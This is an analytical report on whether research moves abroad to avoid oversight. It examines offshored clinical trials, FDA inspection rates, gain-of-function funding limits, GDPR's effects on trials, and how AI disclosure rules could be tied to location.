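# Moving research abroad to avoid oversight: clinical trials, pathogen research and AI disclosure

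## Why research moves abroad, and what would count as evading oversight

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to another country because its rules or enforcement are lighter, while keeping the benefits of the home country's market or money. In research, this accusation comes up mostly in two fields. Drug companies run a growing share of their trials outside the country whose regulator will judge the drug, and governments have paid for risky virus experiments in foreign laboratories. Some of this may be done to escape oversight, but some plainly has other causes, such as cheaper hospitals or a disease that is rare at home. Artificial intelligence raises the same question of whether developers would take their work elsewhere if one country required them to disclose what their models can do.

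### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A new drug is first tested in the laboratory and in animals. Before anyone gives it to a person in the United States, the sponsor (the company, university or agency that takes responsibility for the trial) must file an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the IND is formally an exemption that, once in effect, lets the sponsor ship an unapproved drug for testing but not market or promote it.

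The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, lists what goes into the file: animal results, including toxicity; how the company makes the drug; the plan for each study, known as a protocol; and data from any earlier use in people. The agency then has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the IND takes effect, according to *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), also in the Code of Federal Regulations. Reviewers can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, if they see an unreasonable risk, an unqualified investigator or too little information, but they rarely do so.

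Testing in people usually runs in three phases. Phase 1, which includes the first-in-human trial, gives the drug to about 20 to 80 people to find out how the body handles it and how much they can tolerate. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients and looks for side effects and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 and supplies most of the safety data. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs entering phase 1 get past it, as do 33% of those entering phase 2 and 25–30% of those entering phase 3, so about six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human testing get through all three. The sponsor then files a marketing application, which requires two large controlled trials according to the agency's guide, and the FDA decides whether the drug can be sold.

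In Phase 1 trials, FDA reviewers concentrate on the safety of the volunteers. From Phase 2 on, the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to assess the science as well, and whether the trial is likely to produce data good enough for approval. In every phase, the sponsor must tell the FDA about new protocols and serious side effects, and report on the whole programme once a year. So a company that runs its Phase 1 trial abroad mainly skips the review that protects the first people to take the drug.

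### Who runs a trial abroad, and what the regulator sees

The sponsor of a drug trial usually relies on an investigator, typically a hospital doctor, to give subjects the drug or direct the people who do. Many sponsors also hire a contract research organisation (CRO), a company that can take over designing the protocol, monitoring the sites and preparing documents for the FDA. To protect the subjects, an independent ethics committee reviews the trial plan. When the trial is in another country, the committee is usually local, and so is the first regulator to review the plan, if any does.

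American law does not require an IND for a trial outside the United States, according to FDA slides for sponsors. A sponsor may file one anyway, or may put only the American sites of a multinational trial under the IND, an option that the Danish Medicines Agency's *Clinical trials under US legislation* describes for hospitals in Denmark. Under a rule that the FDA rewrote in 2008, results from foreign sites outside the IND can still support an American application if the trial followed good clinical practice (GCP), the international standard for running trials. According to FDA (2012) guidance, GCP covers ethics committee approval, subjects' informed consent and data integrity.

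In *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Bollyky (2026) pointed out that the FDA learns of many first-in-human trials in China only when, and if, the sponsor submits the data to support a later IND. By then the subjects have taken the drug, and nobody can undo any harm it did. Roughly three drugs in ten go no further than Phase 1, so a company may well test a drug abroad, see it fail and never have a reason to tell the FDA. The trials the FDA knows least about are therefore likely to include many that went badly.

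Yet many companies have voluntarily opened an investigational new drug application (IND) for their foreign trials because it made the FDA readier to accept the data, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Key Considerations for Foreign Clinical Trials When Looking Abroad for Product Development* (2025). The firm gives no count, and a company that plans to sell in the United States has a selfish reason to do this. Still, these companies kept their trials under FDA oversight when they moved them abroad.

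### Pathogens, AI models and the reach of a national rule

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is outside the current debate, which concerns work that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade vaccines and drugs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the term entered public debate in 2011 over two H5N1 bird flu projects funded by the National Institutes of Health. Supporters say such experiments show which mutations to watch for and help in making vaccines; opponents fear that an accident or a deliberate release could start a pandemic. Some American oversight applies to everyone, such as the requirement to register laboratories that hold any of a list of especially dangerous agents. But the policies aimed specifically at gain-of-function work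 apply only to federally funded research, and the same report cites an estimate that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector.

The newest policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), has the same limit. It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad, but according to a footnote, stopping such research by every American entity would take further legislation. The policy strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight, and adds that failing to do so may hurt their chances of federal money later.

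In AI regulation, pre-market disclosure is a duty to report a product's properties, tests and risks to the state before selling it. It is weaker than drug regulation, which also requires the state's approval. Internal use is a developer's use of a model within its own organisation, whether or not it later releases the model, for instance to write software or to help build the next model.

Location matters to all of these because a government has to tie each rule to something, such as a place, a sale, funding or a company. The requirement to have an IND covers trials in the United States, so a trial in Shanghai doesn't need one. Marketing approval is tied to sales, so a company that tested its drug in Shanghai still needs the FDA's permission to sell it in Chicago. Funding conditions can apply in any country, but only to those who take the money. A government can also regulate a company's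 work overseas, although foreign subsidiaries and partners complicate this, and the government's inspectors may have no right to enter foreign sites.

Most of these are hard to apply to internal use of AI. A drug company that tests abroad must submit its data to the home regulator if it wants to sell at home, and the regulator can set terms at that point. A developer that uses a model internally may have nothing to submit. The model can run in a data centre in one country while staff use it from another, and the developer can benefit at home from better software or faster research without selling the model. A disclosure law triggered by sale would miss internal use even if the developer never moved. A law triggered by the location of the computers would give the developer a reason to move them, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

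### Offshoring and arbitrage

Offshoring is moving an activity abroad for any reason. It becomes regulatory arbitrage only if oversight at the destination is lighter, the activity moved for that reason, and whoever moved it keeps the home market or home funding. Suppose a company tests a malaria drug in a country with very few inspectors, but chose the country because it has a great deal of malaria. This is offshoring but not regulatory arbitrage, although the shortage of inspectors may still put patients at risk. A company that shuts its American business and sells only in Asia has escaped the FDA, but this isn't regulatory arbitrage either, because the company has given up the American market.

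Evading oversight does not imply a crime, and running a trial abroad without an IND is legal. The term is most useful if it means that the work would have stayed at home had the two countries been equally strict. This may be impossible to settle for a single trial, even for the people who chose the site, because they had several reasons at once. For a thousand trials, one can at least try to estimate how many would have stayed.

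"Lighter" can also mislead, because on paper Chinese and American trials must meet much the same standard. China joined the body that issues the international good clinical practice (GCP) guidelines in 2017, and then adopted them. Bollyky's complaint is largely about how trials are run in practice, and how little of that the FDA can check.

### The rival reasons for a move

Six reasons recur, and most real decisions probably involve more than one.

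- Cost. Bollyky puts early-stage trials in China at a third to a half of the American price. The Chinese state has also offered the industry tax holidays, cheap loans and discounted land.
- Speed. He says the same trials run three to five times faster.
- Patients who have had no earlier treatment. Previous drugs can blur the effect of a new one, and untreated patients are hard to find where good medicines are routine. Some specialised Chinese hospitals can enrol hundreds of people at one site.
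- A growing local market. FDA slides on international trials note that they let a sponsor enter several markets at the same time.
- Scientific need. The disease may be common only elsewhere, or a regulator may doubt that results from one population hold for another.
- Lighter oversight, which can mean a shorter application, a more pliable ethics committee or inspectors who seldom come.

The figures for cost and speed are second-hand. Bollyky, a global health scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations who was urging Congress to win trials back, cites them from an essay on China's drug industry and an article by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner. The figures are reliable enough to show that the gap is large, so a company would have a strong motive to move trials to China even if Chinese and American oversight were identical.

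Regulators also encouraged some of the movement abroad. *Foreign Clinical Trials Under Scrutiny*, in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, describes how they worked with industry to widen the acceptance of foreign data, so that patients would get new therapies sooner and no one would repeat a trial just because the first was run in another country. Repeating a trial can be unethical because it may expose people to risk without producing new knowledge. A 1998 guideline set out how to weigh ethnic differences and when a "bridging study" could help apply results from one region to another.

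Speed is the hardest of the six to interpret. China cut the approval time for a first trial from years to months and then to weeks. A regulator can save that much time by clearing a backlog and hiring reviewers, or by no longer reading the files properly, and the approval time alone doesn't show which happened. Bollyky holds that China's process does not sufficiently uphold patient safeguards, but he recommends Australia's quick notification route as a model for Congress because an ethics committee must still approve each trial and the drug regulator can still inspect and intervene.

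The FDA's formal review of an IND takes 30 days, so if American trials start much later than Chinese ones, most of the delay must come from other steps. These might be producing the animal studies and manufacturing data that the file must contain, negotiating contracts with hospitals, or finding patients. Only the data requirements are oversight. Knowing that a company went abroad "for speed" is therefore not enough to tell whether it is avoiding a regulator. We also need to know which steps the faster country left out.

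### Three tests for the evidence

If lighter oversight caused the moves, it should have left traces. Three are worth looking for.

The best evidence that a rule caused research to move is a shift in trials soon after one country tightens its rules or another loosens them, provided that comparable activity the rule did not touch stayed put. Other changes made at the same time can easily weaken this evidence. China opened itself to multinational trials in 2015, adopted the international guidelines after 2017 and sped up its approvals from 2018, while investing heavily in the industry throughout. Faster approvals and subsidies would explain a jump in Chinese trials after 2018 equally well.

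One test of whether research moved to avoid oversight is whether it went to countries where oversight was lighter. Inspection rates and the powers of ethics committees are better measures of oversight than speed or cost, which would make Australia look as lax as anywhere. Even with these measures, finding that research moved to countries with light oversight is only suggestive, because countries with few inspectors often have low wages too. The opposite finding is more informative, because if the work went mostly to strict countries, avoiding oversight cannot be the main reason it moved.

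One test of whether research moved abroad to avoid oversight is whether those who moved it said or recorded that this was the reason. The strongest evidence comes from emails, board papers and grant files, particularly if the writer never expected an outsider to read them. Surveys are weaker evidence because few executives will choose "weaker patient protection" as their reason when they can choose "faster start-up" instead. Before a rule passes, the bias runs the other way, because a company that dislikes the proposal gains by threatening to leave.

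| Kind of evidence | Moved when the rule changed? | Went where oversight was lighter? | Reason on record? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts of trials by country | Only with figures from before and after, and a comparison group | Only with a separate measure of oversight | No |
| Inspection records | No | They supply the measure | No |
| Report on a single trial | No | Yes, for that trial | Sometimes |
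| Surveys and interviews | Rarely | No | Yes, as far as people are candid |
| Internal documents, grant files and audits | Sometimes, for one organisation | Yes, for that organisation | Yes, when the files give reasons |
| Models and forecasts | No | No | No |

Together, the first two tests can make a fair case that a rule shifted activity, even if nobody admitted to it. A confession alone proves that arbitrage happens, but not how often. Forecasts belong in the bottom row, even when they come from a respected source. For example, the Congressional Research Service warned that cutting off gain-of-function funding could encourage researchers to move to countries with fewer restrictions. This expectation is reasonable, but it cited no laboratory that had left.

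## Counts of where trials are run and how often they are inspected

In a 2009 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Seth Glickman and colleagues counted foreign trials using ClinicalTrials.gov, the American government's public register. They found that the 20 largest American drug companies ran a third of their trials only at foreign sites, according to *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA. Any trial with an American site needs an IND, so these companies could have run at most a third of their registered trials without the FDA's knowledge. The true share was probably smaller, because sponsors also file INDs for some foreign trials.

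Bollyky writes that developers jumped at the chance to run early trials abroad after the FDA changed its rule on foreign data in 2008. He cites *Trends in the Globalization of Clinical Trials* by Fabio Thiers, Anthony Sinskey and Ernst Berndt, but he dates the study to 2007, so it can't show how anyone responded to the 2008 rule.

The move abroad also began much earlier, according to the inspector general's figures. Foreign doctors' share of the investigators named in INDs more than doubled between 1998 and 2008. A 2001 audit had already found that their number rose through the 1990s and that research was spreading to countries with little experience of trials. Because these doctors worked under INDs, sponsors weren't using them to avoid the FDA's review, though they may have expected fewer inspections.

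### The drugs approved in 2008

For the 2010 audit, the inspector general's staff set out to review all 129 applications with clinical trial data that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of these, 114 were for drugs and 15 for biologics, a group that includes vaccines and blood products. Eight were paper files that the FDA couldn't find. Of the other 121 applications, 97 (80%) had data from at least one foreign site, but only ten relied on foreign data alone.

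The auditors then counted subjects and sites in the 193 trials with complete records, most of which were "pivotal" trials, the main evidence for approval. Foreign sites made up 54% of nearly 12,000 sites and had 78% of some 300,000 subjects. The 78% is high partly because one trial of a biologic in Sweden enrolled almost 83,000 people at 14 sites. Without that trial, the foreign share of subjects falls to about 69%. For drugs alone, it was 57%.

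Western Europe had 60% of the foreign sites and 58% of the foreign subjects. Germany alone had more than 1,000 sites in the drug trials, while India had 49 and China 32. A company trying to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to choose Germany, so the audit is fairly strong evidence that lighter oversight was not the main reason for running late-stage trials abroad in this period. However, the audit covers only approved drugs, so it would miss a careless trial in a country with lax oversight if the company then dropped the drug.

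Central and South America seem to fit the suspicion better, mostly because of biologics trials at a small number of sites. The region had only 7% of foreign sites but 26% of foreign subjects. It averaged more subjects per site than any other region, and more than three times as many as Western Europe. The country tables in the audit's appendix show that about 54,000 of the region's 60,000 subjects were in biologics trials, at just 52 sites. Nicaragua, Panama, Venezuela and the Dominican Republic each had a single site with more than 4,000 people. In drug trials, the region averaged about 15 subjects per site, compared with seven or eight in Western Europe.

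A company that needs tens of thousands of volunteers has a reason to go wherever one site can enrol 4,000, even if the local regulator is strict. But the FDA inspected no sites in those four countries, although its reviewers told the auditors that they chose sites for inspection mainly because of high enrolment. It also inspected none in Peru, which had 13,628 subjects, the fourth-largest total in the audit. FDA inspectors visited 20 of the 72 countries, and the other 52, which included Denmark and Norway, had 21% of all subjects.

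### How much less often the FDA inspected abroad

For these applications, the FDA inspected investigators at 102 of 5,459 American sites (1.9%) and 45 of 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%). An American site was about 2.7 times as likely to be inspected, but both rates were very low, so moving a site abroad cut its chance of inspection by only about 1.2 percentage points. A sponsor also couldn't count on avoiding inspection altogether, because the FDA inspected at least one site for almost every original application (one for a new product rather than a new use of an approved one). The difference in inspection rates seems too small to explain why anyone would move a large trial overseas.

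The gap also has practical causes. According to FDA officials, inspectors working abroad usually had one week, including travel, could not easily stay longer if they found something wrong, and needed visas and translators. The budgeted cost was about $40,000 per inspection, roughly the same at home and abroad.

The audit also reports that the FDA was 16 times more likely to inspect an investigator at an American site than at a foreign one. This figure comes from a regression, a statistical model that allowed for differences between original applications and later supplements. The model counted all of a trial's sites in the same country as one case, rather than counting each site separately.

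Suppose a trial has 40 sites in the United States and two in each of 20 other countries, and inspectors visit one American site and one foreign site. They have visited one site in 40 both at home and abroad. The model, though, counts each country in a trial as one case, so the inspectors have covered the only American case and just one of the 20 foreign cases. The 16 is also a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when inspections are common. The 2.7 is the better measure of how much less likely a foreign site was to be inspected.

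Neither figure includes early trials run abroad without an IND. Several FDA reviewers told the auditors that these were becoming more common, but nobody had counted them. The inspector general recommended that the FDA monitor the trend, and the agency replied that it would explore whether tracking such applications was feasible.

### China's share of the world's trials

China supplied only 424 of the nearly 93,000 people in the audit's drug trials. Bollyky puts China's share of trials started worldwide at 1% in 2009 and roughly 30% in 2024. He cites a July 2024 report from the data company IQVIA, which can't cover the whole of that year. *From Free Rider to Innovator*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, counts registered trials instead. It puts China's share at less than 8% in 2010 and finds that China had more trials a year than the United States by 2020.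 If China's share was close to 8% in 2010, it is very unlikely to have been 1% in 2009, so these sources are probably counting different things.

Other counts differ in source and scope. Clinical Trials Arena (2026) counts only cancer trials, using figures from the data firm GlobalData. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *China is winning the first mile of drug innovation*, relies on unnamed industry estimates of how many trials Chinese companies start. The broadest count, reported second-hand by the careers site AcademicJobs, covers everything on the World Health Organization's registry platform, which pools national registers.

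| Source | What it counts | China's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bollyky, citing IQVIA | Trials started worldwide | 1% in 2009, roughly 30% in 2024 |
| *From Free Rider to Innovator* | Registered trials | Under 8% in 2010, ahead of the US by 2020 |
| Clinical Trials Arena | Cancer trials, by start date | 25% in 2016, 31% in 2018 |
| Washington Examiner | Trials of innovative drugs started by Chinese companies | Barely 5% a decade ago, roughly 30% now |
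| AcademicJobs | All trials on the WHO platform | 24% from January 2024 to June 2025 |

Several of these figures are near 30%, but partly by coincidence. The Washington Examiner's count includes a Chinese company's trial in Australia but not an American company's trial in Shanghai, while a count of trials in China includes only the Shanghai trial. Of the two, only the Shanghai trial could be a case of an American company avoiding the FDA.

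Counts also depend on which register is searched. American law requires sponsors to put many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, while many Chinese sponsors use China's own register. *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* gives figures for CAR-T, a treatment that re-engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Up to June 2020, ClinicalTrials.gov listed 357 Chinese CAR-T trials, and as many as 150 more were only in the Chinese register. A count from ClinicalTrials.gov alone would have missed up to 30% of the Chinese trials.

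Broader counts can include too much. On the WHO platform, India has 23% of trials, almost level with China. But registers also list studies of surgery, diet and exercise, and a country can run thousands of these without testing a new drug for any foreign company. Sources also differ on the number of trials. *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, a summary by Stanford's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI) of its working paper, has China passing 5,000 trials a year by 2024. *Can China Sustain Its Rise as a Global Pharmaceutical Innovator?*, by Beyrer and Liu, gives 7,100 for China and 6,000 for the United States.

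None of these figures separates out the trials most relevant to evasion, which are first-in-human trials that companies run in China without an IND while planning to sell the drug in the United States. Georgetown University's *Over the Past Decade, Early-Stage Drug Innovation Shifted Toward China* (2026) reports that early-stage drug development nearly doubled worldwide between 2015 and 2025 and that China's share grew substantially, though the United States remained the largest single source. But the researchers counted drug programmes by where they originated, and a programme that originated in Boston may have its first trial in Shanghai.

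The Stanford summary attributes 88% of the increase after 2015 to domestic Chinese firms. A Chinese firm that tests its own drug in China hasn't moved anything abroad, so if the figure is right, most of the growth isn't offshoring, let alone regulatory arbitrage. The working paper traces the growth mainly to a reform of what China's national insurance pays for. The remaining 12% could still include many American and European companies that left to avoid the FDA. When an American company licenses a drug that a Chinese firm has already tested, American patients may also depend on a trial the FDA didn't review beforehand, even though nobody moved the trial abroad.

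### Inspections since the audit

In fiscal 2009, 119 of the 458 inspections of investigators by the FDA's drug centre (26%) were outside the United States, according to *Good clinical practice regulatory inspections*, an article written for Indian trial sites. *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) counted 2,836 routine inspections supporting drug applications from 2017 to 2023, of which 827 (29%) were abroad. Its three writers are FDA officials who used the agency's internal databases. The total includes some inspections of sponsors and CROs, but 86% were of investigators.

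The yearly number of inspections fell from 527 in 2017 to 284 in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most travel and inspectors made only 37 foreign visits. By 2023 it had risen to 403. *FDA BIMO inspection trends*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a broader total that rose from around 650 in fiscal 2021 to over 1,000 in fiscal 2024, but this includes animal laboratories, ethics committees and remote assessments. Staffing also limits inspections. *Clinical Research*, by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the FDA has persistently lost investigators and that a new one can take up to a year to start working alone.

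Bollyky testified to Congress that only 20 of 2,732 FDA inspections between January 2016 and July 2023 took place in China, while 93% took place in the United States. His footnote credits McGuire and colleagues, but they give no figure for China. The numbers come from *Unveiling quality of clinical trial in China* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), which used the FDA's public database. It counted 2,540 inspections in the United States, 148 in Europe, 24 in Japan and 20 in China, and left out all other countries. Outside the United States, it included only trials that ran in several regions at once. The omission of countries such as Canada, India and Brazil probably explains much of the difference between its 93% US share and the 71% that McGuire and colleagues found.

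The count of 20 inspections in China looks sounder than the 93% figure. Fang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *International comparison and assessment of the quality of drug clinical trial implementation*, also report 20 inspections for the same period, after 25 between 2009 and 2015. The articles share authors and data, so this is not independent confirmation. Bollyky attributes the total of 45 to another study, but it also comes from Huang and colleagues. FDA inspections in China thus fell from between three and four a year to fewer than three, only partly because of the pandemic, while the number of trials there rose into the thousands.

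Even so, dividing 20 inspections by all Chinese trials would be unfair to the FDA, because many of those trials test drugs for the Chinese market and their data may never reach an American reviewer. A fair rate would divide by the number of Chinese sites in applications to the FDA, as the inspector general did for 2008, but neither McGuire and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report that number.

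When inspectors did go abroad, they found no more problems than at home. McGuire and colleagues report that 84.5% of inspections abroad and 79.8% of those in the United States ended with no action needed. Serious violations were too rare to compare: there were four abroad and five at home in seven years. For China, Huang and colleagues found that the share of inspections needing no action rose from 48% in 2009–2015 to 85% in 2016–2023.

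This is evidence against the belief that foreign sites are generally worse, but it is limited. The 85% is 17 of 20 inspections, and the article's authors include an official of China's drug regulator and employees of two drug companies. They also warn that the comparison with American sites may be biased, because the foreign inspections all came from multiregional trials. The FDA usually announces routine inspections in advance.

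A falling rate of violations may also reflect weaker inspections. Among all the inspections that McGuire and colleagues studied, the share in which inspectors issued a written list of possible violations fell from 23.5% in 2017 to 10.4% in 2023. McGuire and colleagues suggest that electronic records and better monitoring may have contributed to the drop. But Beth Weinman, a lawyer who used to work for the FDA, told Hayes (2025), in *7-year FDA review finds improved GCP compliance*, that fewer inspections and less experienced inspectors might explain more of it.

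The FDA can still carry out inspections in China. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) cites the agency's visits to Chinese investigators before it approved the drug penpulimab in April 2025. In September 2026 a senior FDA official told the trade news site BioSpace that the agency had added inspectors at its China office and elsewhere abroad, but did not say how many.

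### Motive and the missing comparison

Trial registers don't record why a sponsor chose a country, and a country's share of trials can fall sharply without any trial moving abroad. If a country runs half of the world's 1,000 trials and, ten years later, 35% of 2,000, its share has fallen even though it runs 200 more trials. Early-stage drug development nearly doubled in the decade to 2025, so much of China's gain could have come from new trials rather than relocated ones.

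Inspection counts can show that the FDA rarely visited a country, but not whether sponsors knew or cared. The audit can't establish where the companies that enrolled thousands of people in Peru would have run their trials if the FDA had monitored trials there as closely as in Ohio.

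## Studies of what happened when the rules changed

Economists can't repeat the 2000s with more FDA inspectors in Peru to see what would have changed. But they can compare places where governments tightened or loosened the rules with places where the rules stayed the same. Their usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in a group that the new rule covers and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that it doesn't cover. Suppose two countries each host 100 drug trials a year, and one passes a stricter law.

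| | Year before the law | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country with the new law | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Country without it | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Difference | | | −30 |

After the law, trials fell by ten in the country that passed it and grew by 20 in the other country. If they would otherwise have grown by 20 in both, the law reduced the number of trials in the first country by 30, or 25% of the 120 it would have had. A simple before-and-after count would show a loss of only ten. The larger estimate depends on an assumption that researchers can't check directly, so they look at earlier years. If trials in the two countries rose and fell together before the law, they would probably have continued to do so without it.

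The same numbers could also mean that each country would have had 105 trials without the law, and that the law caused 15 to move from one country to the other. No research would have been lost, but the method would still give 30 because it counts each trial that moved twice, as a loss in the first country and a gain in the second. To distinguish trials that moved from trials that never happened, researchers need to track how many trials each company runs across all countries.

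### Europe's trial directive

The European Union adopted its Clinical Trials Directive in 2001 to protect patients and harmonise procedures, and gave member states until 1 May 2004 to put it into effect. Before then, hospitals that ran a trial together had usually shared responsibility for it. The directive made a single sponsor responsible for safety reports and for the quality of the work at every site, and sponsors had to buy insurance to cover this responsibility.

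Academic researchers soon reported a steep fall in trials. Markus Hartmann, a cancer researcher, told Science|Business that the number of trials run by academic institutions halved between May 2004 and March 2005. Brian Moulton, who ran an Irish cancer research group, wrote in Applied Clinical Trials that applications to start trials had dropped by 25% in Sweden and 40% in Ireland since the deadline.

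Kent Woods, the head of Britain's drug regulator, doubted that these figures showed a lasting decline. His agency had advised researchers to apply before the deadline, so he expected a dip just after it. Britain had also changed its ethics committees and research governance rules at about the same time. Moulton's article reports that Cancer Research UK, a large charity, was still starting only half as many new studies in March 2006, nearly two years after the deadline. Early applications alone probably don't explain that, but the other British reforms could explain some of it.

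None of these figures comes with a proper comparison group. The closest thing to one is a remark by Patrick Therasse of the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC) that the decline was smallest in France and the Netherlands, which had not yet written the directive into national law. This points to the directive as the cause, but his figures show new trials falling over a decade from only 27 a year to seven or eight. Science|Business presents these as a count for Europe, but they are so small that they presumably cover only the EORTC's own trials. With so few, two or three trials could determine which country appeared to have the smallest decline. Therasse also placed the steepest fall after the directive's publication in 2001, so some of it may have come before the new rules were binding.

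Few of these trials are likely to have moved abroad. Academic doctors often compare drugs that are already on sale, or different kinds of surgery, mostly in their own patients, so they can't move their trials to another country. Polish researchers told a meeting in 2006 that academic research had fallen by 90% because their national law required all drugs in a trial to be free. Drug companies, which could have moved more easily, had told Woods that they could cope with the directive. Some were expanding in Asia at the time, but trials there also cost a fraction of the European price. The directive probably did the most damage to researchers who couldn't move their trials.

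### Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Anyone who handles personal data about people in the EU must have a legal basis and a specific purpose, and needs extra safeguards to send the data to many other countries. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. An American drug company that recruits trial patients in Munich has to comply. Recruiting them in Boston instead would be regulatory arbitrage, because the company would avoid much of the burden and could still sell the drug in Europe.

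Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao, two American business school researchers, compared drug companies that had done a lot of research in Europe before GDPR with companies that had done less. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines*, the companies that had done a lot of research there ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials after the law took effect. Their trials also took longer, were less likely to finish and used fewer sites in the EU.

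Many of these trials seem to have been dropped rather than moved. Kang and Kao report in their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR is worse than you had thought* (2025), that affected firms started fewer trials, enrolled fewer patients and used fewer sites. If the firms had just replaced European sites with sites elsewhere, their totals should have held steady. Less exposed companies may have taken up some of the dropped research, so the worldwide loss could be smaller than 18%. Because "exposed" here means "heavily active in Europe", anything else that hurt European research from 2018 on, such as uncertainty over Brexit, could be mistaken for an effect of GDPR.

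The drop in trials may have come partly from a shortage of partners. Companies formed fewer new collaborations and worked slightly more with existing partners, which shut out young firms in particular. UCLA Anderson Review describes a much bigger drop in partnerships at small firms than at large ones, but the abstract reports little variation by firm size.

Koski (2025), in *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments*, studied research spending rather than trials. The sample was 390 drug and biotechnology firms that were among the world's biggest research spenders between 2013 and 2023. Some had their headquarters in places that adopted strict privacy laws in those years: Britain, Japan, South Korea, and the EU and its close neighbours. The rest were based in countries that did not, and nine in ten of them were American. Koski matched firms in the two groups by sales, profits and number of employees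 in 2015. Four years after a law took effect, the firms under it were spending about 39% less on research than the comparison predicted. Makers of food, drinks and cars, which use little personal data in their research, showed no such fall.

The timing casts some doubt on the claim that GDPR was responsible. Spending barely changed in the first two years, then dropped in the third and fourth, which for European firms were 2021 and 2022. Koski suggests that a European court ruling of July 2020, which struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, made the drop larger. That is plausible, but the pandemic may also have raised American research spending more than European spending in those years.

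Koski counts spending by where a firm has its headquarters, not by where it does the research, so a Danish firm that moved all its trials to Texas at the same cost would show no fall in spending. The 39% is therefore an estimate of research that firms gave up. Koski acknowledges that the study doesn't observe relocation directly, and infers it from the difference between firms with no foreign affiliates, which cut their spending by 63%, and multinationals, which cut theirs by only 27%. Perhaps multinationals cut less because they could shift work to countries with laxer privacy laws.

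The multinationals' smaller cut may simply reflect their size. When Koski splits the firms by size instead, the cut is 50% for small and medium-sized firms and 28% for large ones, almost exactly the figure for multinationals. The 63% estimate is also very uncertain. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true figure could easily lie anywhere between 23% and 82%, and the figure for multinationals between 10% and 41%. These ranges overlap, so the evidence that being able to move research abroad made the cut smaller is weak.

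### Looking for the missing trials elsewhere

Two researchers in Israel examined whether trials had moved to countries with weaker privacy laws. Their paper, *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* (2022), published in Frontiers in Medicine, used nearly 250,000 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between January 2011 and July 2021. They fitted a straight line to the monthly numbers before May 2018 and checked whether later months departed from it. In countries without strict privacy laws, the numbers of Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials rose well above the line. The numbers didn't change significantly in countries with GDPR or similar rules, or in the United States, which the researchers counted as covered because of California's privacy law.

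The increase was also larger in less free countries. The researchers compared the share of each country's trials that began after May 2018 with the country's civil liberties score. The correlation was −0.48, so differences in civil liberties account for about 23% of the variation between countries. Among countries with at least 250 trials, the biggest increases were in Pakistan, Turkey, Mexico, Hong Kong and Egypt.

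This is roughly the pattern one would expect if companies had moved early trials to escape privacy laws. But trials that moved to Pakistan should have left somewhere else, and ClinicalTrials.gov shows no significant fall in trials in the countries with privacy laws. The researchers also used the World Health Organization's larger collection of registers, where they found a significant drop in Phase 2 trials in GDPR countries but none in Phase 1, although Phase 1 trials had increased the most elsewhere.

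The researchers conclude that industry led the shift, because industry-funded trials rose by 18% in countries without privacy laws and stayed level in the others. But in the countries without these laws, trials that tested a treatment rose by 28% and observational studies by 48%, so trials without industry funding must have grown even faster than those with it. Local hospitals and universities probably ran many of the trials without industry funding, and those trials hadn't moved from another country.

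A civil liberties score is also a poor measure of privacy law. Taiwan had one of the five largest increases among countries with at least 500 trials, but Koski notes that it has its own data protection act. China is also in the group without strict laws, and its trials were growing quickly for other reasons. California's law didn't take effect until January 2020. The researchers say they can't prove that privacy laws caused the change.

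They found no matching change in where papers' first authors worked, and suggest that Western researchers were running trials in poorer countries without involving local colleagues much. But results often appear years after a trial begins, so many papers on these trials would not have come out by July 2021.

Koski also offers signs that trials moved. Europe's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023, but that period began five years before GDPR, and China's growth would have reduced every other region's share anyway. The same paper cites an industry report in which the EU's share fell only from 25% to 19%. Koski also reports that the proportion of new European trials with sites in several countries rose from 29% to 35%, and suggests that companies kept some sites in Europe while recruiting more patients elsewhere. The article in Frontiers in Medicine doesn't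 support this, because trials with sites in both kinds of country grew by only 2% after May 2018, compared with 13% for trials that kept to one kind.

GDPR may have particularly harmed trials that had to send data across the Atlantic. Koski cites a study, described in the Cato Institute's *How Data Localization Restrictions Hurt Health Care*, that associates the law with a 47.5% fall in major EU countries in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Trials overall increased in both the EU and the United States, so if the law caused the fall, it deterred one kind of foreign research without making Europe unattractive for trials in general.

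### China's faster approvals

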